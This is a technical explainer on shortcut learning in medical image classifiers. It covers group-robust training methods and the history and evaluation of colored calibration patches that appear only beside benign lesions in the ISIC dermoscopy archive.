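# Empty and near-empty artifact groups in dermoscopy and medical imaging datasets

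## Artifacts, groups and group-robust training

Dermatologists examine suspicious moles through a dermoscope, a magnifier with a built-in light. Archives of the resulting photographs are now used to train software that classifies lesions as benign or malignant. The photographs may also show a ruler, a colored patch or a smear of surgical ink beside the mole. Chest X-rays can show drains, cables and the metal tokens that some hospitals use as markers. Objects and marks like these, which are visible in a medical image but are not part of the disease, are called artifacts.

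Artifacts cause problems when they occur mostly or only with one diagnosis; those that occur equally often with every diagnosis do little harm. In the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) archive, colored patches appear beside almost half of the benign lesions but no malignant ones, so the archive has no images of a malignant lesion with a patch beside it. Standard machine learning methods for imbalanced data assume that there are at least a few examples of the rare kind of image.

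### Training on the average

An image classifier is a function with millions of adjustable numbers, its parameters, written θ. For an image x it returns a probability for each possible label. A loss function ℓ scores the answer, usually by the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label y, so a confident wrong answer costs a lot and a confident right one costs almost nothing. Training repeats one small step many thousands of times: compute the loss on a batch of images, then shift every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. The usual target is the average loss over all n training images,

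$$\hat L(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i),$$

and minimizing it goes by the name of empirical risk minimization, or ERM. Every image counts the same. Nothing in the formula separates a right answer that rests on the lesion from a right answer that rests on the ruler.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses "shortcut" for a decision rule that scores well on ordinary benchmarks but fails when conditions change. The word also refers to the feature the rule relies on, which predicts the label in the training data but not because of the disease. In the paper's example, a small network learned to distinguish stars from moons using training pictures in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures of the same kind, but its accuracy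 fell to chance once position no longer predicted the label. It could also have separated the training pictures by shape, or by counting white pixels because the moons were smaller, and a test set from the same pool cannot show which of these rules a network has learned.

Medical examples follow the same pattern. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that worked on X-rays from the hospitals that supplied its training data but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) cites a chest X-ray model that was substantially worse at recognizing a collapsed lung when the patient had no chest drain. Since a drain is the common treatment, the model did worse on untreated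 patients, for whom a diagnosis matters most.

Shortcut learning requires a feature that correlates with the label and a training procedure, such as ERM, that accepts any feature that separates the labels well enough. Networks also tend to learn simple, prominent features before complex ones. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) bases its method on this tendency, known as simplicity bias. A saturated disc of color is a much simpler visual feature than the pigment pattern of an early melanoma. Adding images from the same sources may not help, because even very large datasets keep their systematic biases.

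### Groups, and two ways to weight them

Researchers group the images by label and artifact status, so two labels and two statuses give four groups.

| | No patch | Patch |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | benign without patch | benign with patch |
| Malignant | malignant without patch | malignant with patch |

A model that treats a patch as a sign of a benign lesion can classify the benign lesions with patches (upper right cell) correctly from the patch alone, but it would also call a cancer with a patch (lower right cell) benign. The same method can define groups for any label and any attribute, and *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses it in a benchmark of 12 datasets that range from bird pictures to clinical notes.

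Write $n_g$ for the number of training images in group g and $L_g(\theta)$ for their mean loss. The ERM target then becomes

$$\hat L(\theta)=\sum_{g}\frac{n_g}{n}\,L_g(\theta).$$

The average weights each group by its share of the images, $n_g/n$. A group with one percent of the images gets one percent of the weight, so a model can get nearly all of that group's images wrong while the average still looks excellent.

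The obvious repair is to cancel the fraction. Inverse-frequency reweighting multiplies each image's loss by $w_g=n/n_g$, which gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_{g_i}\,\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)=\sum_{g}L_g(\theta),$$

where $g_i$ is the group of image i. Now every group counts equally, whatever its size. Drawing training images from each group with equal probability has the same effect on average, and many implementations do that instead.

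Group distributionally robust optimization, or Group DRO, replaces the sum with a maximum. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, worked out how to use it with large neural networks. The objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{g}\;L_g(\theta),$$

that is, find the model whose worst group has the lowest mean loss. This is the same as preparing for the worst possible mixture of the groups, because the worst mixture is always the one made up entirely of the worst group. A clinic that sees the same four kinds of image in other proportions therefore falls within what the objective covers.

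In practice, the group with the highest loss keeps changing, which makes training unstable, so Sagawa and colleagues smooth the maximum. Their algorithm gives each group a positive weight $q_g$, and the weights sum to one. At each step it draws an example, multiplies the weight of that example's group by $\exp(\eta_q\ell)$, where $\ell$ is the example's loss and $\eta_q$ is a step size, and rescales all the weights to sum to one again. It then updates the model with a step proportional to the group's weight. A group with high loss gains weight, so its images produce larger updates until its loss falls.

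A made-up example shows how fast the weights can shift. Suppose four groups start with equal weights, the step size is 0.1, one group has a loss of 2 and the other three have a loss of 0.1. If the losses stayed fixed, the high-loss group would hold about 94 percent of the weight after twenty updates per group. In actual training the losses would change, which is the purpose of the reweighting. Shen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, add a penalty that keeps the weights closer to equal and learn its strength from held-out data.

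Unlike Group DRO, reweighting fixes the group weights in advance from the counts, although a small group is not necessarily a hard one. MultiNLI is a collection of sentence pairs in which negation words such as "never" often occur with the label "contradiction". On its worst group, reweighting was 64.8 percent correct, slightly below plain ERM at 66.4 percent, while Group DRO reached 77.7 percent. Sagawa and colleagues suspect that reweighting overemphasized the rare group at the expense of others.

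If the loss is convex in the parameters (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys), then under mild conditions there is provably some fixed weighting for which the Group DRO solution is also optimal. This can fail when the loss is not convex, as with neural networks. In a counterexample with just two data points, the Group DRO solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every choice of weights leads to a solution with a worst-case loss of 1.0.

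Both methods require a group label for every training image, so somebody has to record which photographs contain a patch. The trained classifier takes only the image as input.

### Waterbirds, where the tools work

Waterbirds, the standard test bed for these methods, contains no medical images. Sagawa and colleagues built it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds, with ocean or lake for water and bamboo or broadleaf forest for land. The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird, and the background serves as the artifact. In the training set, 95 percent of each kind of bird appears on its matching background. Garg and colleagues list the resulting counts.

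| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

A rule that ignores the bird and reads only the background gets 4,555 of these 4,795 images right, or 95 percent. It also gets every waterbird on land wrong. To catch this, researchers report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the test group where the model does worst:

$$\mathrm{WGA}=\min_{g}\mathrm{Acc}_g.$$

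The background rule scores zero on it. Inverse-frequency reweighting gives each of the 56 waterbirds on land a weight of about 86 and each landbird on land a weight of about 1.4, and the effect is large. These are the test accuracies that Sagawa and colleagues obtained, in percent:

| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.0 | 63.7 |
| Inverse-frequency reweighting | 95.1 | 88.0 |
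| Group DRO | 93.5 | 91.4 |

Group DRO's average accuracy is 3.5 points lower than ERM's, but its worst-group accuracy is almost 28 points higher. The averages weight the test groups by their share of the training set, which favors ERM.

Group DRO's gain depends on how the network is trained. With default settings and long training, the network fitted every training image, so even the worst group had almost no training loss left for Group DRO to reduce. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was then only 76.9 percent on Waterbirds, and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, it was 41.1 percent, the same as ERM's. A much stronger penalty on large parameters, or stopping training early, restored the gain.

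Later papers report different accuracies for group DRO on the worst Waterbirds group, with 90.6 percent in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) and 82.2 percent in Roder and Schweighofer's experiments for *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026). Roder and Schweighofer chose when to stop training by overall validation accuracy, whereas Sagawa and colleagues used worst-group validation accuracy, which may explain part of the gap. A difference of a few points between methods from different papers probably means little.

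Waterbirds is also a favorable dataset for such a test. Its makers paste the birds onto backgrounds themselves, so they could include many waterbirds on land in the validation and test sets. Sagawa and colleagues note that tuning for the worst group would probably be harder and noisier with a skewed validation set. Validation sets drawn from hospital data are skewed in this way.

In medicine, sensitivity is the share of malignant images that a classifier labels malignant, and specificity is the share of benign images that it labels benign. Sensitivity pools the two malignant groups in the table of lesions, and specificity pools the two benign ones, each in the proportions found in the test set. Pooling can hide lower accuracy in one group. If half of the benign test images contain a patch and a model classifies all of those correctly but only 80 percent of the others, its specificity is 90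 percent on the test set but will be 80 percent in a clinic that uses no patches.

Both measures also depend on a threshold, the probability above which the software reports "malignant". Lowering the threshold catches more cancers but causes more false alarms. Sohoni and colleagues warn that a single threshold chosen to reach a target sensitivity across all images can leave the true sensitivity on a harder subgroup well below that target.

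### Near-empty and empty groups

Waterbirds has a near-empty group of 56 images, 1.2 percent of the training set. In medical collections, the smallest group's share can be even lower. The smallest group in CXRMultisite, a chest X-ray dataset in the benchmark of Yang and colleagues, has 574 of 338,134 training images, so inverse-frequency reweighting would multiply the loss on each image in that group by almost 600. A near-empty group still has a mean loss, and both methods can act on it. But a handful of images gives a poor estimate of the loss on new ones, and a large network can memorize them. Shen and colleagues prove a bound on the worst-group error of their method. Part of the uncertainty in that bound shrinks only with the square root of the smallest group's size, so halving that part takes four times as many images from the group.

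Garg and colleagues list three groups for the ISIC lesions, where Waterbirds has four, because no malignant lesion comes with a patch. The empty group has no images to reweight, and its mean loss, which Group DRO needs, would be zero divided by zero. A model still has to learn something about lesions to fit the training set, because benign and malignant lesions both occur without a patch. But the data don't determine how the model should classify an image that has both a patch and signs of malignancy.

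When two of the four groups are empty, the harmful case is the one in which every benign lesion has a patch and no malignant lesion does. Label and artifact then coincide in every training image, so a model can classify the whole training set correctly from the patch alone. If both patch groups are empty instead, there is no patch shortcut to learn, and if both malignant groups are empty, there is no classification task.

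Researchers can produce this pattern in Waterbirds by leaving out the 240 birds on the "wrong" background. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) calls such a fully correlated version *Waterbirds-100%*. When Roder and Schweighofer trained without those 240 images, the worst-group accuracy of Group DRO fell from 82.2 to 27.6 percent, below the 33.4 percent of plain ERM. Medical datasets can have the same pattern without anyone removing images, if all the images of sick patients come from one hospital and all the images of healthy people come from another.

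## How colored patches came to appear only on benign ISIC images

In *Conditional dependence tests reveal the usage of ABCD rule features*, Reimers, Penzel and colleagues (2021) traced the colored patches to the Study of Nevi in Children (SONIC), a study of ordinary moles, or nevi, in schoolchildren. Over 9,000 of the first 10,000 images in the ISIC archive come from SONIC. Reimers and colleagues note in their supplement that all the patched images among those 10,000 show benign nevi in children from that study.

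### Adhesive dots in Framingham

SONIC's investigators wanted to know how moles appear, change and fade during childhood, so they had to find the same mole again years later. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Stability and Volatility of Melanocytic Nevi* (Scope, Dusza and colleagues, 2011) compares the first two rounds of photographs. In fall 2004 the team invited all 691 fifth-graders in the schools of Framingham, Massachusetts, and 443 took part. During the annual scoliosis examination, the team photographed each child's back and then took dermoscopic close-ups of up to four moles: the largest and a randomly chosen one from each of the upper and lower back. Three years later, the team photographed 366 of the children again.

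The team stuck a color-coded adhesive dot below each chosen mole. The dots helped them find the moles again and calibrate color and distance in the overview photographs. A dot that close to a mole can easily appear in the dermoscopic close-up too. Machine learning papers have since called the dots band-aids or calibration charts, and the second name is more accurate. Each mole got a dot because it was in the study, regardless of its suspected diagnosis.

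The first round covered 945 moles, and the second covered 936 of those plus 186 new ones. If the team took one dermoscopic image per mole at each visit, the two rounds produced about 2,070 images. The archive holds more than four times as many. Later rounds probably account for much of the rest, since the study enrolled children at ages 11 to 14 and followed some of their moles until age 17, according to the investigators' summary for the Skin Cancer Foundation (2018).

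### An association created by merging

In November 2026 the ISIC Archive still listed a collection of 9,251 images, dated February 2015 and described as "Moles in children." Its size and description fit SONIC. The benign labels are based on clinical assessment, a lack of change in repeated photographs, or both.

The other ISIC collections drew on different patients. One early set of 557 images, "Moles and melanomas", contains only biopsied lesions, and sample records from the ISIC Archive include patients aged 50 and 85. According to the archive's descriptions, MSK-2 has 4,880 images of biopsied lesions, including over 500 melanomas, and MSK-4 came from a search for patients with a history or suspicion of melanoma. *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images* (Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler, 2018) then added 10,015 images, mainly from a university clinic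 in Vienna and a skin cancer practice in Australia.

The size of a group in the merged archive is the sum of its sizes in the separate collections c:

$$n(\text{malignant, patch})=\sum_{c} n_c(\text{malignant, patch}).$$

The SONIC term is zero because SONIC has no malignant lesions. The other terms are zero because, as far as the published counts show, none of the cancers in those collections are patched. A patch carries no information about the diagnosis within SONIC, where every lesion is benign, or within a collection that has no patches. It becomes a perfect sign of a benign lesion only when the collections are merged.

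More photographs from the same study would hardly help, because melanoma is rare in children, as *Dermoscopic monitoring of pediatric melanocytic nevi regarding pattern and diameter changes* notes. A SONIC ten times as large might still contain no malignant lesion with a colored patch. *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets* (2019) also cautions that the archive's class frequencies do not reflect any real-world population.

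### Three counts of the same archive

Three teams downloaded the archive with the same code and published counts. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretations are Useful*, wrote the code for CDEP, a method that penalizes a network for relying on the patches. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, and Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, reused it.

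| | Benign | Benign with patch | Malignant | Malignant with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rieger and colleagues | 19,372 | about half | 2,282 | 0 |
| Nauta and colleagues | 19,298 | 8,973 (46.5%) | 2,506 | 0 |
| Le and colleagues | 17,881 | 8,349 (46.7%) | 2,513 | 0 |

None of the teams explains why its totals differ from the others'. Rieger and colleagues left out 2,247 images with an unknown or uncertain diagnosis. Curators can also add images to the archive and revise diagnoses. Between the first two downloads, the malignant count rose by 224 while the benign count fell by 74, so new uploads can't be the only cause.

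The third download has 1,417 fewer benign images than the second. Of the missing images, 624 (44 percent) had patches, close to the share among benign images overall. The gap looks more like an incomplete download than a withdrawn collection, especially as the archive still lists all 9,251 pictures of children's moles, but this is a guess based on the totals.

The number of patches a team counts also depends on how it finds them. Rieger and colleagues split each image into regions of similar color and flagged those whose average color was far from that of typical light skin. This method can miss patches close to skin color, and Nauta and colleagues found that some of the resulting masks didn't cover the whole patch. If every patched image comes from SONIC, then by their count 97 percent of the SONIC collection has a visible patch.

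If patches were as common beside malignant lesions as beside benign ones, the download by Nauta and colleagues would contain

$$2{,}506\times\frac{8{,}973}{19{,}298}\approx 1{,}165$$

malignant images with a patch. The actual number is zero, which chance can't plausibly explain.

### Newer releases

The archive has grown a great deal since these counts. *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) reports 70,843 lesions with a recorded age, 62,291 of them benign and 8,552 malignant. Even if all the SONIC images were among them, they would make up at most 15 percent of the benign lesions, whereas patched images had made up almost half. The patch is therefore a less common cue in a full download today. But the group of malignant images with patches stays empty unless some of the added images show a cancer with a patch. Balancing the classes doesn't fill it either. One collection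 added in 2025 has 8,530 melanomas and 8,530 other lesions, but these totals don't show how the patches are distributed between them.

Researchers also keep using the old subsets. Reimers and colleagues report patched images in the data for ISIC's 2017 and 2019 challenges, its public competitions in skin lesion analysis. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) still uses, as its medical test case, ISIC data in which only benign lesions have patches, following the setup of Rieger and colleagues. The 2024 challenge, with 401,059 training images, differs because ISIC switched from dermoscopy images to crops from three-dimensional photographs of the whole body.

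### What comes along with the patch

Nearly every patched image comes from one study, SONIC, so the patch is only one of many things that set these images apart. The patients are children, and SONIC imaged only moles on their backs. The team used one camera model with a 60 mm macro lens and a dermoscopy attachment, and stored the pictures at three million pixels, whereas the rest of the archive comes from many devices. Nauta and colleagues resized every image to 224 by 224 pixels, after which a millimeter of skin probably covers a different number of pixels in SONIC images than in many others. A network could learn to recognize SONIC images from any of these differences without using the patch.

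The lesions photographed with patches also seem easier to classify as benign. Nauta and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier and then replaced the patches in the test images with generated skin. The classifier still classified 78.8 percent of these lesions as benign, compared with 53.7 percent of the benign lesions that never had a patch. The researchers suggest patches may occur more often beside lesions that are clearly benign. But the classifier was trained on thousands of SONIC images, so it could have been relying on signs of the camera or the young skin.

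A result from Rieger and colleagues helps with that problem. They trained one network without any patched images, and so without most of SONIC. They measured its AUC, the chance that it gives a random malignant image a higher malignancy score than a random benign one. The AUC was 0.88 on test images without patches and 0.93 on all test images. Because the malignant images are the same in both tests, the second figure is a weighted average over the two kinds of benign image. With 46 percent of the benign images patched,

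$$0.93\approx 0.46\,a+0.54\times 0.88,$$

which puts *a*, the AUC against patched images alone, at about 0.99. So a network that had never trained on a patched image found these lesions very easy to tell from cancer. Part of this may still be the dot itself, since Nauta and colleagues found that an unfamiliar patch can push a network's answer toward benign. Taken together, though, the two experiments make it likely that SONIC lesions are easier for reasons besides the patch.

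Pasting colored patches onto melanoma images would not fully fix the problem. An image of a melanoma in an 85-year-old with a patch pasted beside it still differs from the SONIC images in patient age, camera and scale, and the SONIC versions of those features remain associated with the benign label.

### Rulers, a milder case

Rulers are also unevenly distributed, but they leave no group empty. Rieger and colleagues found some kind of measure in 13 percent of the malignant images and 5 percent of the benign ones, though they call the count very rough. They attribute the difference to doctors often wanting to show the size of a lesion they have judged to be cancerous. This habit has many exceptions and operates within a single clinic, whereas the colored patches were part of one study's protocol.

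Applying the percentages to their totals gives roughly 300 malignant and 970 benign images with a ruler. About 24 percent of the ruler images would then be malignant, compared with 10.5 percent of all images. Calling every lesion with a ruler malignant would be wrong about three times in four, so a ruler is at best weak evidence of malignancy. Their networks still learned to use it. A ruler biases a network toward calling a benign lesion malignant, whereas a colored patch biases it toward calling a cancer benign.

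The smallest ruler group, the 300 malignant images, would get a weight of about 73 under inverse-frequency reweighting, somewhat less than the 86 for waterbirds on land, so the standard tools can be applied to it. Rulers and surgical markings are very unevenly distributed in ISIC's 2017 and 2020 training data, and *Skin Deep Unlearning* (2021) needed weighted losses to keep training stable.

### Why a correlation table can miss an empty group

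In *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020) labeled 2,594 images from the 2018 ISIC challenge and 872 from a teaching atlas by hand for seven artifacts: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and patches. The atlas images had no patches. They found only modest correlations between the artifacts and the diagnosis.

That seems to clash with a patch that never occurs beside a cancer, but a modest correlation is just what one should expect. For two yes-or-no variables, the Spearman correlation they used is the same as the ordinary correlation coefficient. If $p_m$ is the share of malignant images, $p_a$ the share with the artifact, and no image has both, then

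$$\rho=-\sqrt{\frac{p_m\,p_a}{(1-p_m)(1-p_a)}}.$$

For the download by Nauta and colleagues, with 11.5 percent malignant and 41 percent patched, this gives a correlation of −0.30. If only 5 percent of the images had a patch, it would be −0.08, which is weaker than the ruler's correlation of about 0.10 in the rough count above. The coefficient shrinks as the artifact gets rarer, even though there are still no malignant images with patches. Printing the table of group counts is a better way to check a dataset, because a zero is obvious there.

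Bissoto and colleagues offered two other explanations for how networks could be so biased when the correlations were so modest. A network might add up many weak cues, or the important cues might not be among the seven. They thought the second explanation more probable, and gave the example of slight differences in equipment that people can't see. The history of the patch fits that explanation fairly well, since a change of study brings a change of camera, patients and procedure.

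### Do trained classifiers use the patch?

Reimers and colleagues tested this without editing any images. Let X be the area of the patch, Y the true diagnosis and Ŷ the network's prediction. Patch area and prediction will be related simply because both are related to the diagnosis. The test therefore holds the diagnosis fixed and asks whether a relation remains:

$$X\not\perp\!\!\!\perp\hat Y\mid Y.$$

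The team reasoned that if predictions still vary with patch area among lesions of the same kind, the link must come from the network. They ran three statistical tests of dependence, one of them sensitive only to linear relations, and counted a feature as used when at least two tests detected dependence. As a check, they tried four features that should hardly matter, such as the lesion's angle in the image. The method flagged these in only 2 of 92 cases.

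It flagged the patch in 22 of 23 classifiers and the patient's age in 20, but sex in only 4. The 23 classifiers are not independent, since 15 are variants built on three network designs and 8 are the separate outputs of one ensemble. Both false alarms in the check came from that ensemble and concerned an image's position in the archive, where pictures from the same source get consecutive numbers.

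The test shows only that predictions correlate with patch area, which also correlates with everything else that distinguishes SONIC images. A network that reacted to children's skin and ignored the patches could also fail the test. That explanation is less likely, however, because over 9,000 of the 10,000 images in the patch test came from SONIC, so much of the variation in patch area was among SONIC's own images.

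All of this evidence comes from benign lesions, because no malignant image contains a patch. Researchers therefore have to create images of malignant lesions with patches to test how a classifier treats them. When Nauta and colleagues did this, sensitivity fell from 88.6 to 19.1 percent.

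## Testing a classifier on a group that has no images

If an archive has no malignant lesions with patches, no test set drawn from it has any either. Nauta and colleagues set aside a random 20 percent of their ISIC download for testing, and none of the 492 malignant images in that share had a patch. Calling every patched lesion benign improves a classifier's score on such a test, because it gets all the patched benign images right and there are no patched malignant images to get wrong.

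The classifier trained in the ordinary way had a specificity of 75.0 percent on the full test set. That figure combines 99.9 percent on benign lesions with a patch and 53.7 percent on those without one. Its sensitivity was 90.2 percent, but this does not measure how well it detects cancers with a patch.

### Pasting patches in and painting them out

The classifier was VGG16, a standard image network already trained on other pictures. Nauta and colleagues trained only its final layers, for ten passes through the training images. They counted a lesion as malignant if its predicted probability of malignancy was above 0.4. They chose this threshold after looking at the spread of predicted probabilities, in order to favor sensitivity.

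For the first test, they cut colored patches out of benign images, using the color-based segmentation of Rieger and colleagues, and pasted them into the malignant test images. They discarded by hand the images in which a patch overlapped the lesion, which left 361 of the 492. They then ran the original and edited versions of each image through the unchanged classifier. Including the discarded images made no significant difference.

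The second test did the opposite and removed the patches from benign test images by inpainting, which fills a masked region with plausible generated pixels. The team took an inpainting network trained on celebrity faces and trained it further on skin images without patches, hiding random ellipses near the image border for it to fill in. They also widened the patch masks slightly, because a leftover rim of color could lead the network to restore the patch.

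To measure the effect, they averaged the change in predicted probability. Let B be the set of malignant test images, x an original image and x⁺ the same image with a pasted patch. The mean absolute deviation is

$$\mathrm{MAD}_{\text{paste}}=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B}\bigl|P(\text{malignant}\mid x^{+})-P(\text{malignant}\mid x)\bigr|.$$

For the set A of benign images with a patch, with x⁻ as the inpainted version, it is

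$$\mathrm{MAD}_{\text{remove}}=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x\in A}\bigl|P(\text{benign}\mid x^{-})-P(\text{benign}\mid x)\bigr|.$$

An absolute value does not show the direction of the change, so the team also counted how many images had scores that moved away from the correct label and how many had scores that crossed the threshold.

| | Patch pasted beside malignant lesions | Patch removed from benign images |
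|---|---|---|
| Correct before the edit | 88.6% | 99.9% |
| Correct after the edit | 19.1% | 78.8% |
| Mean absolute deviation | 0.462 | 0.268 |
| Moved away from the correct label | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Crossed the threshold | 69.5% | 21.1% |

The 69.5 percent must be a share of all 361 edited images, or about 251, because it equals 88.6 minus 19.1. In one passage, Nauta and colleagues instead describe it as a share of the cancers that the classifier had recognized before the edit. The classifier had recognized about 320, so the patch made it miss 78 percent of them.

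Removing patches did less damage partly because the threshold was 0.4. The classifier gave patched benign lesions a malignancy probability close to zero, and removing the patches raised it by an average of 0.27, which left most of the lesions below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, many more would have become false alarms. The lesions also seem easy to classify, as the previous section explained.

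### Is it the patch or the editing?

Editing an image can change it in unintended ways, so Nauta and colleagues ran several checks. They first inpainted random ellipses in test images that had no patch. The median structural similarity index between the original and inpainted images was 0.978. This index compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 for identical images. Sensitivity fell from 90.2 to 87.0 percent and specificity rose from 53.7 to 55.9 percent, so inpainting by itself made the classifier slightly more likely to predict "benign". Removing real patches made it more likely to predict "malignant", so a side effect of inpainting can't explain the lost specificity and may even have masked some of it.

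The classifier's predictions changed a lot for a few images in this check. In many of these, the ellipse covered part of the lesion. In a few, it erased ruler marks and the malignancy probability dropped, which fits the weak link between rulers and cancer in the archive.

A pasted patch might also lower the probability by hiding useful parts of the image. To test this, the team used skin to fill the exact area the patch had covered in the malignant images. The large drops in probability did not appear, so the patch itself must have caused them.

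The team did not run a control in which they pasted an unrelated object, such as a gray disc, beside the same lesions. A classifier they retrained on images without patches also lost sensitivity when they pasted a patch in, so part of the original fall probably comes from the presence of an unfamiliar object rather than a learned link between patches and benign lesions. Both causes are equally bad for a patient, but a researcher needs to separate them to measure how much of the shortcut a repair has removed.

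Pasting changes only the patch, which isolates its effect but means that 19.1 percent is not a forecast for real photographs of patched cancers.

Penzel and Denzler (2025), in *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, replaced the single before-and-after comparison with a series of small steps. They blended colored patches into melanoma images, five random patches per image, and compared networks trained with and without patched moles. The patches came from images outside the training and test data, so a network could not have memorized them. If $I_x$ is the image at step x of the series 𝔛 and F is the network's output, their score is the average steepness of the output along the way:

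$$\frac{1}{|\mathfrak{X}|}\sum_{x\in\mathfrak{X}}\bigl|\nabla_x F(I_x)\bigr|.$$

A score of 0.01 means the output changes by one percentage point per step on average. The score also captures an output that rises and then falls back, which a comparison of the two end points would miss. To separate a real effect from noise, Penzel and Denzler shuffle the outputs 10,000 times and check whether the true order gives an unusually high score.

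The score needs some care, because it barely separated biased from unbiased networks in their own example with cats and dogs. They gradually darkened an animal's fur and tested three networks, two of which had been trained on data where fur color matched the label. The biased networks scored 0.0109 and 0.0110, and the unbiased one scored 0.0099. The predicted label changed only for the biased networks, so it makes sense to report the number of changed diagnoses alongside any average shift.

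### ERM baselines that disagree

Several other teams have trained plain ERM classifiers on ISIC images and reported accuracy by group. Some built the missing group and some left it out.

Le and colleagues pasted patches onto malignant images for both validation and testing. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert did so again in *Out of Spuriousity* (2024), a later paper on pruning trained networks. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) studied how to train networks to ignore image regions that people have marked as irrelevant, and tested only the three groups that have images. *Model Patching* (2020) measured ERM accuracy for cancers on ordinary malignant images, and used a constructed group with patches to check separately whether a network relies on the patches.

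The table gives the accuracy of ERM on each group, in percent. A dash means that there is no separate figure.

| | Network | Images in the constructed test group | Benign, no patch | Benign, patch | Malignant, no patch | Malignant, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues | VGG16, final layers trained | 361 | 53.7 | 99.9 | 88.6 | 19.1 |
| Le and colleagues (2023) | ResNet50 | 479 | 94.3 | 100 | 64.4 | 65.0 |
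| Le and colleagues (2024) | ResNet50 | 821 | – | – | – | 34.4 |
| Heo and colleagues | small network, four convolutional layers | none | 55.9 | 96.5 | 79.6 | – |
| *Model Patching* | – | used only as a check | – | – | 65.6 | – |

Sohoni and colleagues also used only the existing groups, dividing only the benign images by patch. They counted an image as patched if and only if it came from SONIC, so their patch group consists of the images from that one source.

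The last column ranges from 19 to 65 percent. In the 2023 experiment, the pasted patch made almost no difference, and the worst group was malignant lesions without a patch. This was close to a paired comparison, since the malignant counts add up to the 2,513 images in the download only if each of the 479 test lesions appears twice, once unaltered and once with a patch.

Part of the spread comes from the threshold. Nauta and colleagues' classifier catches most cancers and raises a false alarm on nearly half of the unpatched benign lesions, while the 2023 classifier of Le and colleagues does roughly the reverse. The two may be at different points on a similar trade-off. A threshold of 0.4 also doesn't mean the same thing for every network. The VGG16 classifier flagged about 32 percent of the test images, of which only 11 percent were malignant. If its probabilities had matched the true frequencies,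 at most 28 percent of the images could have reached 0.4. Its probabilities are therefore too high, which makes the threshold more lenient than 0.4 suggests.

But a threshold can't easily explain why pasting a patch lowers one classifier's score by 70 points and doesn't change another's. Differences between the networks may explain some of the gap. VGG16's feature layers were frozen, so it could only recombine features it had learned on other pictures, and those probably capture a disc of saturated color more clearly than the structure of a mole. A network that can adjust all its layers has a better chance of learning the lesion's features.

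The two papers by Le and colleagues still differ, although they use the same architecture, an ISIC download with the same totals, and a pasting method that both trace to earlier work. The gap between 65.0 and 34.4 percent is too large to come from the choice of test images, since sampling error in groups of this size is about two points. On Waterbirds, the two papers report worst-group accuracies for ERM of 72.9 and 74.9 percent, so their training procedures can't be very different in general. The later experiment had fewer malignant training images, 1,571 against 1,914, but that difference seems too small to explain the gap.

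The pasted patches are the more likely cause. Their size, color, edge sharpness and distance from the lesion could all differ even when the same procedure is followed twice, and neither paper reports them. The 2023 results are weak evidence that accuracy is sensitive to these details. Over five training runs, the standard deviation of accuracy on malignant images was 1.4 points without a patch and 5.2 points on the same lesions with a patch.

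In the 2024 comparison, Le and colleagues write that the repair methods that start from a trained network all used the same ERM baseline. But their figures for one of these methods, deep feature reweighting, which retrains only a network's last layer, match the 2023 results to the decimal, while their ERM figures do not. They may have reused the reweighting figures from the earlier experiment. If so, the gap between those figures and the 34.4 percent baseline overstates the method's improvement.

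All this makes it risky to compare ISIC results across papers. Even within a paper, worst-group accuracy may not measure the shortcut. In the 2023 experiment, the worst group was ordinary cancers, so lowering the threshold for calling a lesion malignant could alone have raised worst-group accuracy. The change in accuracy on the same lesions before and after pasting is a more direct measure. The 2024 paper does not report this change, but a lower limit can be calculated from its average accuracy of 86.9 percent. If that average counts every test image equally, accuracy on the unpatched cancers must have been at least 45 percent, even if every benign image was classified correctly. The patch then lowered that network's accuracy on cancers by at least 10 points.

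Heo and colleagues had no images of patched malignant lesions to test. They took the network's low accuracy on unpatched benign lesions, 55.9 percent, as confirmation that it depends on the patch. That inference is reasonable but indirect. They note that patched lesions appear at a consistently smaller scale and are probably easier to classify even without the patch. If so, a network that ignored patches would still be more accurate on patched benign lesions than on unpatched ones.

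### Choosing a model without the group

Developers train many versions of a classifier with different settings, such as the learning rate or the number of training passes, and keep the one that does best on validation images. For group robustness, they would normally keep the version with the highest worst-group accuracy. When the validation images come from the same archive as the training images, the group that matters most is missing from both, so worst-group accuracy leaves it out.

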